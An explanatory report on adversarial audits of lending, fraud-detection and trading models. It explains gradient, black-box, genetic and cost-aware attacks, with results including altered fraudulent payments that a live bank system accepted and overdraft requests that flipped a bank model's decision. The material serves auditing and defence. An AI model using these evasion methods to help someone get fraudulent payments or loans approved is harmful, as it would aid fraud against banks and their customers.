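# Adversarial testing of trading, lending and fraud-detection models: manipulation, input perturbation and the limits of audit coverage

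## How financial models turn inputs into decisions

Adversarial testing of financial models means searching for inputs that make a model decide wrongly. Banks and lenders use these models to approve loans and block stolen cards, and trading firms use them to place orders. Each model turns a record into a number, and a rule turns the number into an action. People outside the firm supply part of the record, and some of them gain if the action is wrong. In an adversarial audit, testers look for changes those people could make to the record, ideally before anyone makes them.

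These models are now common. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms already used AI, up from 58% in 2022. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), fraud detection (58%) and credit risk modelling (54%) are the most common risk and compliance uses. The headline figures in both surveys don't measure how many decisions run without a person checking them.

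### Who supplies the inputs and who gains

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. She writes her income, her job and the purpose of the loan on a form, and the lender adds its own records and a credit bureau's file. A credit model uses this information to estimate her chance of default, say 0.12, and the lender approves applications below its chosen cutoff, say 0.15. She controls little beyond what she writes on the form. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) gives the total a customer has borrowed in the past as an example of a field that the system fills in and the applicant cannot edit. If the model underestimates her chance of default, the lender may approve a loan she never repays and lose money.

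A fraud model scores a payment, such as 240 spent at an online electronics shop at three in the morning. It uses the card's history, which the bank holds, and the amount, time and merchant type, which the shop and the payment network send. The payer chooses these last three, so a thief with a stolen card number can choose them with the bank's check in mind. When the risk score exceeds a threshold, the bank blocks the payment or sends it to an investigator. Cartella and colleagues explain that this threshold is usually far below 0.5 because a model trained mostly on honest payments gives almost all payments a low score. The thief gains when the bank approves a fraudulent payment. Blocking an honest one inconveniences the customer and loses the shop a sale, so the bank cannot set the threshold at zero.

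Nobody fills in a form for a trading model. Its inputs are market data such as prices, volumes and the order book, which is the list of standing offers to buy and sell. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, describe an experimental model that takes 30 days of Google's share price and predicts its movement over the next 14. A firm might then buy whenever the predicted rise exceeds its trading costs, say 0.3%. Every participant in the market contributes a little of the input with each order, rivals included, and the trader on the other side of a bad order pockets the difference. (Some trading systems also read news through language models, which gives a manipulator a different way in.)

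### Tables, trees and networks

Credit and fraud models mostly work on tabular data, with one row per customer or payment and one column per field. A decision tree sorts the rows with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the balance is below 500 or the account is older than a year, and gives each final group a score. A single tree is crude, so gradient boosting builds many in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds their scores together. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the standard software for this.

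A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function and repeats this over several layers. Its output therefore tends to change gradually as an input changes, whereas a decision tree's output stays flat and then jumps at a split.

Tree-based models are still used in lending and fraud detection for practical reasons. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of retail-bank customers, uses XGBoost because it handles missing values without extra work, captures interactions between fields and trains quickly on ordinary processors. The alternatives are also not clearly more accurate. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) assembled 3,030 tabular datasets and compared model families at their default settings. Of the 1,815 datasets small enough for every family, boosted trees performed best on 31.6%, neural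 networks on 33.9% and TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, on 34.5%. Trees ran much faster than ordinary networks and tended to perform best where the fields had skewed distributions, as amounts of money often do.

The position of trees in lending may be weakening, though. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) still calls boosting the de facto standard. But in its comparison of 33 methods on 14 default datasets, TabPFN-3, a newer version of TabPFN, reached an average AUC of 0.764 against 0.750 for CatBoost. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The lead was small, but it grew when the experimenters made defaults rarer. At a default rate of 0.25%, TabPFN-3 scored 0.718, while CatBoost scored 0.683, slightly below plain logistic regression.

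### How a small change crosses the approval line

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines an adversarial example as an input deliberately and slightly altered, in the direction that most increases the model's error, so that the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Its examples are images, but two fields of a loan application are enough to show the mechanism.

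Let x₁ be yearly income, scaled so that 1 means 100,000, and let x₂ be the share of her card limit that the applicant has used. The lender computes

score = 4x₁ − 3x₂

and approves at 1 or above. An applicant with an income of 50,000 who has used 40% of her limit scores 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the lender refuses. Now move each field by 0.03 in the helpful direction, to 53,000 and 37%. The score becomes 2.12 − 1.11 = 1.01, and the lender approves.

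Whether this is an attack depends on facts outside the table. If she really earns more and has paid down her card, she is a better risk and the approval may be right. If only the record has changed, her ability to repay is the same as before and the model has made a mistake. A person can look at the photograph and see that the panda is still a panda, but cannot tell from a row of numbers whether her finances have really changed.

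Moving every field by an amount ε, each in its helpful direction, raises a linear score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, here 7ε. The applicant needs 0.2 more points, so ε must be at least 0.2/7, or about 0.029. If she can change only her income, she needs 0.2/4 = 0.05, which means claiming 55,000. More fields make the attack easier. Goodfellow and colleagues show that with n fields of average weight m, the score can shift by εmn. With 60 fields and an average weight of 3.5, changing each field by about 0.001 would be enough to gain the same 0.2 points. This explains the fragility of image models, which take in thousands of pixels, better than it explains the fragility of lending models, where an application may have twenty fields and the applicant controls only a handful.

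In a larger model nobody can read the helpful direction off a list of weights. The gradient supplies it. For each field, the gradient gives the rate at which the model's error, or loss L, grows as that field increases. A gradient attack follows it uphill:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the record after t steps, y is the correct answer and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only a plus or minus for each field, and Π brings the record back within the allowed distance from the original. A single step with α equal to the full allowance ε is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. For logistic regression, no other change within the same per-field limit increases the loss more. Their logistic model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on altered ones.

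Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each, because in a nonlinear model the best direction changes as the input changes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their experiments used images, and the results do not rule out an input with a higher loss that gradients fail to reach.

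The allowance ε must be defined, because without a limit any record could be turned into any other. The usual choice, the L∞ norm, caps the largest change to any single field. The L2 norm measures straight-line distance across all fields, and the L0 norm counts the changed fields. Financial records mix amounts in the thousands with yes-or-no flags, and Zeng and colleagues report Pandey and co-workers' argument that L0 suits fraud data better.

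Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. Drawing on their evaluation of a widely deployed machine-learning product, they conclude that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny, precise changes to a model's input, and have no reason to stop at tiny changes if they can make larger ones. This seems right for finance too. A dishonest borrower cares about which fields she can alter and whether the altered record will pass a check, so a useful limit on input changes has to include rules about what a real record can look like.

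### Attacks with and without the model's internals

A tester with white-box access can inspect the whole model, including its gradients, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Outsiders usually have black-box access, and a bank may have little more than that to a model it has bought. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that third parties supplied a third of the AI uses in the Bank of England survey.

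Boosted trees complicate the distinction between white-box and black-box testing. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) notes that they are not naturally differentiable, since the gradient is zero where the model's output is flat and undefined where it jumps. FGSM and PGD therefore give nothing useful when applied directly to an XGBoost model, and even an auditor with the complete model tends to use black-box methods. Gradient attacks would probably become more relevant to a lender's audits if it moved from trees to a neural model such as TabPFN.

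In one black-box method, the attacker queries the model repeatedly. If the model returns a score, the attacker can change a field slightly, see how the score changes and use the results to estimate the gradient. If it returns only yes or no, the attacker can start from a record that the model accepts and move it towards the record they want to submit, keeping only the changes that the model still accepts.

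Cartella and colleagues tried three such algorithms on an XGBoost model of the German Credit dataset, a public set of 1,000 loan applications. The unmodified library versions all failed every time because they counted any risk score under 0.5 as a success. The model's actual threshold was 0.192, so the search stopped too early. With the correct threshold, each algorithm reversed every correct refusal of a risky application. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 and turned a refusal into an approval.

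That 100% figure comes from a laboratory, where the researchers could query their own model freely. A real applicant has a query budget, a limit on how often they can try and see the outcome. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component of the system, and suggested that operators stop answering after several bad inputs.

An attacker can get around a query budget by training a substitute model on similar data, attacking it as often as they like and submitting only the finished records to the real target. This works to the extent that the changes transfer, meaning that they cause errors in both models. Goodfellow and colleagues note that models with different designs often misclassify the same adversarial example. Transferred attacks are weaker, however, than the strongest white-box attacks. The hardened digit classifier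 of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 95% accuracy against transferred attacks and about 89% against the strongest white-box ones. On small colour photographs, the figures were 64% and 46%.

Cartella and colleagues ran a rare test on a live financial system. They built a rough substitute for a fraud model in production, used it to modify 44 fraudulent transactions, and submitted these to the real model. The model gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals, and the system accepted 6 automatically, with no human check. That is 13.6%, though with so few attempts the underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 6% and 27%. The researchers withheld all details of the system, and they assumed the attacker had the training data, which few fraudsters have.

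### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

If 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, or 170 in every 100,000, a system that approves every payment is right 99.83% of the time but catches no fraud. A model that flags 636 of those 100,000 payments, 136 of them fraudulent and 500 honest, catches 80% of the fraud. Yet its accuracy is 99.47%, lower than that of the system that approves everything. Statisticians call this problem class imbalance, in which one outcome is so common that it dominates the count of correct answers.

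The German Credit model shows the same effect in a milder form. Before Cartella and colleagues adjusted its threshold, it had 75.7% accuracy on the validation data and caught 38.1% of the risky applications. With the threshold at 0.192, it caught 95.2% of them, but accuracy fell to 60.0%, lower than the roughly 70% it would have had by approving everyone.

Recall and precision describe a fraud model better. Recall is the share of all fraud that the model flags, 80% in the example above. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are really fraud, here 136 out of 636, or 21%. Lowering the threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall for every threshold. It is 1 for a perfect ranking of payments and about the fraud rate, 0.0017, for a random one.

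The more familiar AUC, used in the earlier credit comparison, comes from a curve that plots recall against the share of honest payments flagged. By that measure, 500 false alarms among 99,830 honest payments is half a percent, which looks negligible even though nearly four in five alerts are false. PR-AUC reflects that high share of false alerts. But it still summarizes only payments as they happened to arrive, so two fraud models with the same PR-AUC can differ widely in how much a thief would have to change to get past them.

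## What an adversarial audit is and how it is run

In an adversarial audit, the tester chooses the inputs, under stated assumptions about what an attacker knows and can change. To audit a fraud model, for example, the tester picks a fraudulent payment that the model blocks, changes something the thief could have changed, and uses the new score to choose the next change. A non-adversarial test might instead measure the model on last month's payments, unaltered.

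### How it differs from other tests

Banks already test their models in several ways.

| Test | What the tester varies | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | The sample: records the model did not see in training | Poor accuracy, faulty data, memorised training records |
| Backtesting | The period: past loans, payments or prices | Forecasts or trading rules that would have lost money |
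| Economic stress testing | The economy: unemployment, interest rates, house prices | Losses when conditions worsen for many customers at once |
| Fairness testing | The group: sex, age, ethnicity | Unequal approval rates or error rates |
| Penetration testing | The way into the computer system: passwords, networks, software flaws | Ways to read or change data without permission |
| Adversarial audit | The fields an assumed attacker controls | Records that get a wrong decision through the ordinary channel |

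An adversarial audit differs from penetration testing, the practice it sounds most like, because the manipulation it tests for doesn't require a flaw in the software. A penetration tester who breaks into a lender's database and edits an income has found such a flaw, but a dishonest applicant can type a false income into the lender's form while the software works as designed.

A model's accuracy in ordinary validation can be a poor guide to how well it withstands attack. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, trained five kinds of neural network on data from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender. Their accuracy on unseen loans was nearly the same, between 66.4% and 69.5%. Under an attack that kept the records realistic, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 53.6%. The network that was most accurate under attack was the least accurate of the five on unaltered records.

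In *PermuteAttack*, Hashemi and Fathi (2020), of Borealis AI and the Royal Bank of Canada, proposed using adversarial search to validate and explain retail credit scorecards. One search can serve both purposes because it finds the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval, which an honest applicant can use as an explanation and a dishonest one can use as an attack.

### The threat model

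An audit's assumptions about the attacker are called its threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the standard vocabulary and sorts attacks by goal. Attackers may want to stop other people from using a system (an availability breakdown), make it produce the output they prefer (an integrity violation), or extract private data or the model itself (a privacy compromise).

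The taxonomy also sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model, for example by putting a false income on a loan form. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. A fraud ring might make a pattern of payments look legitimate for months so that the bank's next model learns to classify it as legitimate.

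Grey-box access falls between white-box and black-box access. The attacker knows part of the system, such as which fields the model uses, but not its weights. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers by knowledge, capabilities and goal, and argues for adding cost, since nobody knowingly attacks at a loss. For the three attackers from the previous section, these parts might look like this:

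| | Dishonest applicant | Card thief | Rival trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a loan the lender should refuse | Get a fraudulent payment approved | Make the firm's model buy too high or sell too low |
| Knowledge | The form, general advice on credit scores, perhaps an earlier refusal | The card details, and which payments went through | Public prices and orders, guesses about the firm's strategy |
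| Control over inputs | Income, job and loan purpose, but not the credit bureau's file | Amount, time and merchant, but not the card's past | Their own orders and cancellations |
| Number of tries | A few per lender, each leaving a record | Several per card until the bank blocks it | Many per day |
| Budget | False documents, risk of prosecution | The price of stolen cards | Capital, trading costs, losses on orders that others accept, legal risk |

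The card thief's control is more complicated than the table shows. A bank computes fields such as "total spent in the past day" from the raw payments, so a thief who changes one amount changes that total too. A tester who edits the total directly may test a payment that no thief could make. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo and colleagues (2023) instead carry each change in a raw field through to the totals that depend on it.

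The number of queries an attacker can make matters just as much. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is few in a laboratory but far more than a loan applicant gets. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research on black-box evasion assumes impractical numbers of queries. However, they found that the attacks' basic assumptions held for some real systems, and because some attacks need few queries, they don't dismiss the threat.

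### The steps of an audit

Auditors first decide what to test. A loan decision may involve an identity check, a credit bureau lookup, the model, the cutoff and an employee who reviews doubtful cases, so testing the model alone can miss weaknesses in the other steps. Evtimov and colleagues examined deployed systems and found that vulnerabilities often came from the code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed these vulnerabilities. In one pattern, a model failed to stop an invalid input, and the models after it processed data they were never built for.

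Next the auditors record who supplies each input, who can change it and who checks it. The search can alter only the mutable features, which are the fields the assumed attacker can change. The auditors then write down the validity rules, which define a feasible input. For example, income cannot be negative, a risk grade must be a whole number from 1 to 10, and a debt ratio must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income, so a search that raises the income must also recompute the ratio. A test that ignores these rules can be misleading as well as too strict. Among normally trained models, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between resistance to attacks that ignored the rules and resistance to attacks that obeyed them.

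An audit should include crude attacks. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers identified 100 adversarial pages among 4,600 that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, wore wigs to get past a face check in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. White-box attacks are still worth running even if no outsider has the access they require, because they give an idea of the worst case.

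The auditors compare each attack with a baseline of random changes that obey the same rules and use the same number of tries. Suppose the attack turns 8% of refusals into approvals. If random changes turn 7% of them, the model is unstable near its cutoff and the attack's search method has added little. If the baseline is only 0.1%, the attack has exposed a weakness that random changes would rarely reveal.

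After that, people who know the product read the successful records by hand. They ask whether the record could exist, whether another control would catch it, and whether the new decision is wrong. The auditors then estimate the harm from the findings that pass this review. Suppose 2,000 dishonest people apply each year, the attack works for 8% of them, half of those pass the document check, and each of the remaining cases costs the lender 10,000. The yearly loss is then 2,000 × 0.08 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 800,000. All four numbers are invented, and in a real audit the number of dishonest applicants would probably be the hardest to know.

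The report should give the threat model, the system version, the number of attempts, and the failures as well as the successes. A repair can be a retrained model, a payslip check or a limit on repeat applications. The auditors then repeat the old attack and try a new one designed to defeat the repair, called an adaptive attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite Tramèr and co-workers, who bypassed 13 published defences with adaptive attacks.

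### Who does the work and how often

Inside a bank, the natural candidates to run an adversarial audit are the model validators, staff who check models that other people built. They can usually see the training data, the code that computes the fields and the model itself, unless a supplier keeps a purchased model closed. Outside auditors see what their contract allows, which may be only documents and a test copy that returns scores.

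Academic partners sometimes get closer to the real system than the public or other researchers can, but they face limits on what they may publish. For *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) ran their experiments on a bank's own server, with a bank employee as co-author. A confidentiality agreement prevented them from naming the model's fields, and they released their code with a public Lending Club dataset instead. Zeng and colleagues list the use of proprietary data as a general limitation of research on financial AI, because outsiders cannot directly reproduce the results.

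An adversarial audit needs several kinds of expertise. Evtimov and colleagues combined AI robustness, machine-learning theory, large-scale reliability and systems security. A bank would also need someone who knows how its customers borrow or pay.

There is little data on how often firms run adversarial audits. Cisco quotes a World Economic Forum survey, the *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, in which 66% of organisations expected AI to have the largest effect on cybersecurity in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment. The 37% figure covers all sectors and counts any kind of process, including those with no adversarial search. The share of banks that run adversarial audits could be well below 37%, or it could be higher because regulators supervise banks so heavily.

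### A worked case: overdrafts at a Luxembourg bank

Ghamizi and colleagues worked with BGL BNP Paribas, which uses a model to decide on overdrafts. When a payment exceeds the customer's balance, the model either approves the overdraft automatically or recommends refusal to an employee, who can overrule it. No employee reviews an approval beforehand, so an attacker wants the model to approve.

The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many separately trained decision trees, in this case 500. It used 46 fields from about a dozen sources. The bank trained it on 275,000 of its 400,000 past requests. The model was right on 99% of those and on 80% of the 125,000 left out of training.

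The researchers assumed that an attacker could change 16 of the 46 fields. The other 30 were fixed, including any that summarised the customer's history over time. An attack succeeded only if the altered record obeyed the validity rules, changed a correct refusal to an approval and contained a request for more than 1,000 currency units.

They first tried existing attacks that ignore the rules. An attack designed for decision trees reversed 74.86% of the forest's correct decisions. Two gradient attacks, run on a neural network trained to imitate the forest, reached 17.30% (PGD) and 80.00% (Carlini-Wagner). None of the altered records were valid, so the real success rate of all three attacks was zero.

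Their own method, CoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm. It starts with one refused request and makes a population of altered copies. It scores the copies, keeps the better one from each of many random pairs, mixes the survivors' fields to make new copies, changes some values at random and repeats. A lower score is better:

score(x) = α·p(x) + β·d(x, x₀) + γ·(1/a(x)) + δ·v(x)

Here p(x) is the model's estimated probability that refusal is right, d(x, x₀) is the distance from the original request, a(x) is the overdraft amount and v(x) measures how badly the record breaks the rules. The weights α, β, γ and δ give the rules first priority and the amount second. The attack is grey-box because it needs the list of fields, the rules and the model's output probability, but no knowledge of the trees.

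The researchers ran it on 4,000 refused requests and compared it with simpler searches on the same requests. Each figure is the share of requests for which the method met the condition.

| Method | Obeyed the rules | Changed the decision | Did both | Did both, above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.00% | 57.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Tree attack, adapted to the rules | 0.20% | 25.85% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
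| CoEvA2 without the distance term | 0.00% | 31.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CoEvA2 without the amount term | 100.00% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0.00% |
| CoEvA2 in full | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |

The full method succeeded on about 340 requests and produced more than 13,000 successful records from them. Without the distance term, the search moved so far from the original request that it never returned to a valid record. Removing the amount term led the search to make small, safe changes, and the resulting overdrafts were too small to matter.

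The result is strong evidence that the model had weak spots among valid records, but weaker evidence that a customer could have found them. With 40 copies over 10,000 generations, the search could use about 400,000 model scores per request. Successful searches met the rules and reached the largest permitted amount within about 200 generations, which still took some 8,000 scores. An insider with a copy of the model could get that many, but not a customer at a payment terminal. The study also treats refusal as still correct for every altered record, which may be wrong if the changed fields describe real money in the account.

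The baseline, called random search, is also flawed. It is the same genetic algorithm with only the rule-breaking term in its score, and it never produced a valid record. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often a random but valid change would have flipped the decision, a rate an auditor would want to compare with 8.45%.

To repair the model, the researchers added 4,000 successful adversarial records, labelled as refusals, to the training data and retrained the forest, a method called adversarial training. They then ran CoEvA2 on 4,000 other refused requests and found no successful attacks, compared with about 340 expected at the old rate. But the study reports no accuracy figures for the retrained forest, and a model that simply refused more people would also resist the attack. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary data. During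 testing, the researchers used the retrained forest alongside the original and treated a request that only the original approved as a likely attack, which limits the damage if the retrained forest is too strict.

Later work covers a wider range of attacks. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) tests two rule-aware attacks on four datasets, and *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) evaluates retraining as a defense against several attacks in peer-to-peer lending.

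### "This attack works" and "we found no attack"

The overdraft study makes both of these claims, one before the retraining and one after. They need very different amounts of evidence.

An auditor needs only one record to show that an attack works. Anyone with access to the same version of the model can submit that record and see the model approve it. The result holds even if the search that found the record was inefficient or lucky. People can still dispute whether the record is realistic and whether the approval is a mistake.

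Concluding that a model is safe because an audit found no attack means making a claim about records that nobody tried. If each of the 16 mutable fields could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁶ combinations for a single customer, and 400,000 tries would cover one in 25 billion of them. A guided search is much better at finding attacks than picking combinations blindly, so the audit is more informative than that fraction suggests, but there is no general way to calculate how much more.

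If the researchers had tested the bank's original model with only the random search and the adapted tree attack, they would have reported zero successes in 4,000 requests. CoEvA2 succeeded on about 340 of the same requests. The zero they got after retraining came from CoEvA2, a better search, but they had just trained the model to resist the examples it found, and they did not try an adaptive attack. Even with the best choice of attack, 4,000 failures would not rule out a small success rate.

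Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers rely on, and that researchers have repeatedly published defences which stronger attacks then broke. They still consider testing before deployment useful, because it can close off many routes and make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in. After a clean result, an auditor can claim this partial protection, provided the claim names the attack and its limits. For the retrained forest, the claim would be that CoEvA2, with up to about 400,000 scores per request, found no valid approval above 1,000 currency units from 4,000 refused requests.

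## Which input changes count as realistic

The claim about the retrained forest covers only valid records, but a valid changed record is not necessarily realistic. Researchers often treat three questions as one, even though the answers can differ for the same change: whether the change is small, whether the changed record could exist, and whether the assumed attacker could make the change.

### One loan, four fields

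Suppose the applicant from the earlier examples asks for 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1% a month. Her record has a field for the amount A, the monthly rate r, the number of months t and the monthly instalment, and a formula ties them together:

instalment = A · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on fraud and credit models, uses the formula that calculates a loan's instalment from its amount, interest rate and term as a validity rule for Lending Club loans. For a 10,000-dollar loan repaid over 36 months at 1% a month, the instalment is 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.01³⁶ / (1.01³⁶ − 1), or 332.14 dollars.

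An attack that lowers only the instalment, say to 300, creates an impossible record, because 36 payments of 300 at that rate repay a loan of about 9,032, not the recorded 10,000. An attack can lower the amount to 9,000 if it also lowers the instalment to 298.93. It can also keep the amount at 10,000 and extend the term to 60 months if it lowers the instalment to 222.44.

| Change to the record | Small? | Feasible? | Can the applicant make it? |
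|---|---|---|---|
| Instalment from 332.14 to 330, nothing else | Yes | No | No |
| Amount from 10,000 to 6,000, instalment recomputed to 199.29 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Credit bureau's count of open accounts from 8 to 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount from 10,000 to 9,900, instalment recomputed to 328.82 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A test that checks only the size of a change would accept the first row and might reject the second, which any applicant can produce by asking for less money. A test that also checks the rules would still accept the third row, although the applicant can't edit the bureau's file. Like the card thief's daily total, the instalment isn't typed in, but it changes whenever the applicant changes the amount.

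Auditors have to write their own rules for which input changes count as realistic, and their choices affect the result. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) limited each Lending Club field to the range between its lowest and highest values in the training data. This excludes any income above the highest in the data, although an applicant could enter one on a form. They also wrote ten rules linking fields to each other and held fixed 19 fields that the lender controls. A record can satisfy all these constraints and still look absurd to an experienced loan officer.

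### How an attack keeps a record valid

The simplest way to get valid records is to run the attack without enforcing the rules and discard the invalid records afterwards. This works badly when a formula links several fields, because a gradient step moves each field in the direction that helps the attack and would satisfy the formula only by luck. For example, it might move the amount to 9,900 and the instalment to 325, when the formula requires an instalment of 328.82.

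An older attack called CPGD tries to steer towards valid records. It subtracts a penalty for each broken rule from the quantity it is trying to increase:

L(x) = loss(x) − Σ penalty(x, rule)

Each penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. The attack then has to balance fooling the model against obeying the rules, and on Lending Club it did neither well enough to reduce the accuracy of any of the five neural networks that Simonetto and colleagues tested.

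The replacement attack, CAPGD (Constrained Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent), repairs the record after every step. If one field must equal a function of other fields, CAPGD overwrites that field with the required value, so the next gradient step starts from a record that satisfies the formula. CAPGD also starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, carries some of the previous step's direction into the next, and halves its step size when progress stalls.

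Evolutionary search, which the overdraft study used on a random forest, needs no gradients. MOEVA, a later evolutionary method, selects altered copies of a record by three criteria at once: whether they cause a wrong decision, how close they are to the original, and how few rules they break. In these experiments it produced 100 new copies in each of 100 generations, so the model had to score roughly 10,000 copies of a single record.

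CAA (Constrained Adaptive Attack) runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. The table shows the percentage of defaulted loans that each Lending Club network still flagged after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Network | No attack | CAPGD without repair | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 38.3 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
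| RLN | 68.3 | 5.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 17.9 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 30.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Repair made a large difference here, most of all for TabNet. It made almost no difference on the phishing and hospital datasets in the same study, probably because those datasets have few or no formulas for a repair to enforce. Their rules are mostly inequalities. For example, a web address must be at least as long as its host name.

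Neither half of CAA can replace the other. CAPGD beat MOEVA by more than 20 points on VIME but lost to it by 16 on TabTransformer. The risk of using only one is clearest on the study's fourth dataset, which records network traffic from hijacked computers. CAPGD failed on every record, so an auditor who ran only that attack would have reported all five models as robust. MOEVA then reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. When Simonetto and colleagues ran MOEVA for 1,000 generations, the accuracy of two more networks also fell to zero.

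These results still depend on a size limit, here a straight-line distance of 0.5 across all the rescaled fields. Simonetto and colleagues say they chose this measure because it is well established, and that nobody has compared the alternatives with human judgement. The Lending Club data also contain only approved loans, so the networks learn to separate good loans from bad ones only among people who passed the lender's checks. Applicants who failed those checks may well behave differently.

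### Measuring a change by its price

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue for measuring input changes by their cost to the attacker instead of their size. In their example, a thief sends a fraudulent 200-dollar payment from an Android phone. Nobody can say whether switching to an iPhone is a small change, or whether 201 dollars is imperceptibly different from 200. But switching phones costs the thief something, and that cost affects whether the thief would do it.

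In their experiments each field has its own price and the prices add up:

c(x, x′) = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

The attacker's utility is the gain from the altered record minus this cost, u = g(x′) − c(x, x′), and the attacker goes ahead only if u is at least some minimum profit τ. If the gain is fixed, each record has its own budget of g(x) − τ. With τ at zero, a thief would spend up to $2,000 to get a $2,000 payment through but only up to $200 for a $200 payment, whereas an ordinary limit on the size of the change would be the same for both.

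Prices can also reflect differences that a distance can't. Raising a field may cost more than lowering it, and each further improvement of the same size may cost more than the last. Kireev and colleagues, for example, assume that a borrower with a credit score between 0 and 1 can pay to be linked to someone with a perfect score, and that each payment halves the gap between her score and 1. Raising her score from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs as much as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95.

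One attack uses a greedy search that tries every permitted change to a single field, keeps the one that moves the model's score furthest per dollar, and repeats. In a comparison with a slower search that is guaranteed to find the cheapest successful record, the median greedy result cost no more than the cheapest one, although a few cost over 100 times as much.

One study's datasets include IEEE-CIS, a public collection of about 590,000 online payments. The attacker could change three fields, at assumed costs of 10 cents for the device type, 20 cents for the email domain and 20 dollars for the type of payment card. Averaged over logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet, the attack reversed 45.3% of correct decisions on a budget of 10 dollars, 56.6% on 30 dollars and 68.2% with no limit. A 10-dollar budget doesn't cover changing the card type, so the 45.3% must come from changes to the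 device type and email domain, which together cost 30 cents.

Attacks can succeed much less often when their cost is limited to what the attacker stands to gain. On a dataset of Twitter accounts, where the task is to detect bots, the same attack succeeded on 87.0% of accounts with no limit on cost. It succeeded on 21.6% when the cost could not exceed the account's value, which the experimenters set by its number of followers. On IEEE-CIS, the same limit reduced success only from 68.2% to 56.2%, because the changes were so cheap.

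Kireev and colleagues also tested a blunt defence, deleting every field the attacker can change. Accuracy on IEEE-CIS fell from 75.5% to 68.5%. On a set of home-loan applications, where they treated 28 of 33 fields as changeable, it fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A lender that excludes every field applicants can influence may therefore have very little useful data left for prediction.

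A less drastic option is to train the model on attacks in which each input change has a price. For the home loans, training against an attacker with the same budget for every loan gave little protection against an attacker who sought profit, and at one budget it raised that attacker's average profit. Training with a budget that grew with the size of the loan worked better. The defender can estimate the prices as long as the estimates are no higher than the real ones, because a model that resists an attack at a low price also resists it at a higher price.

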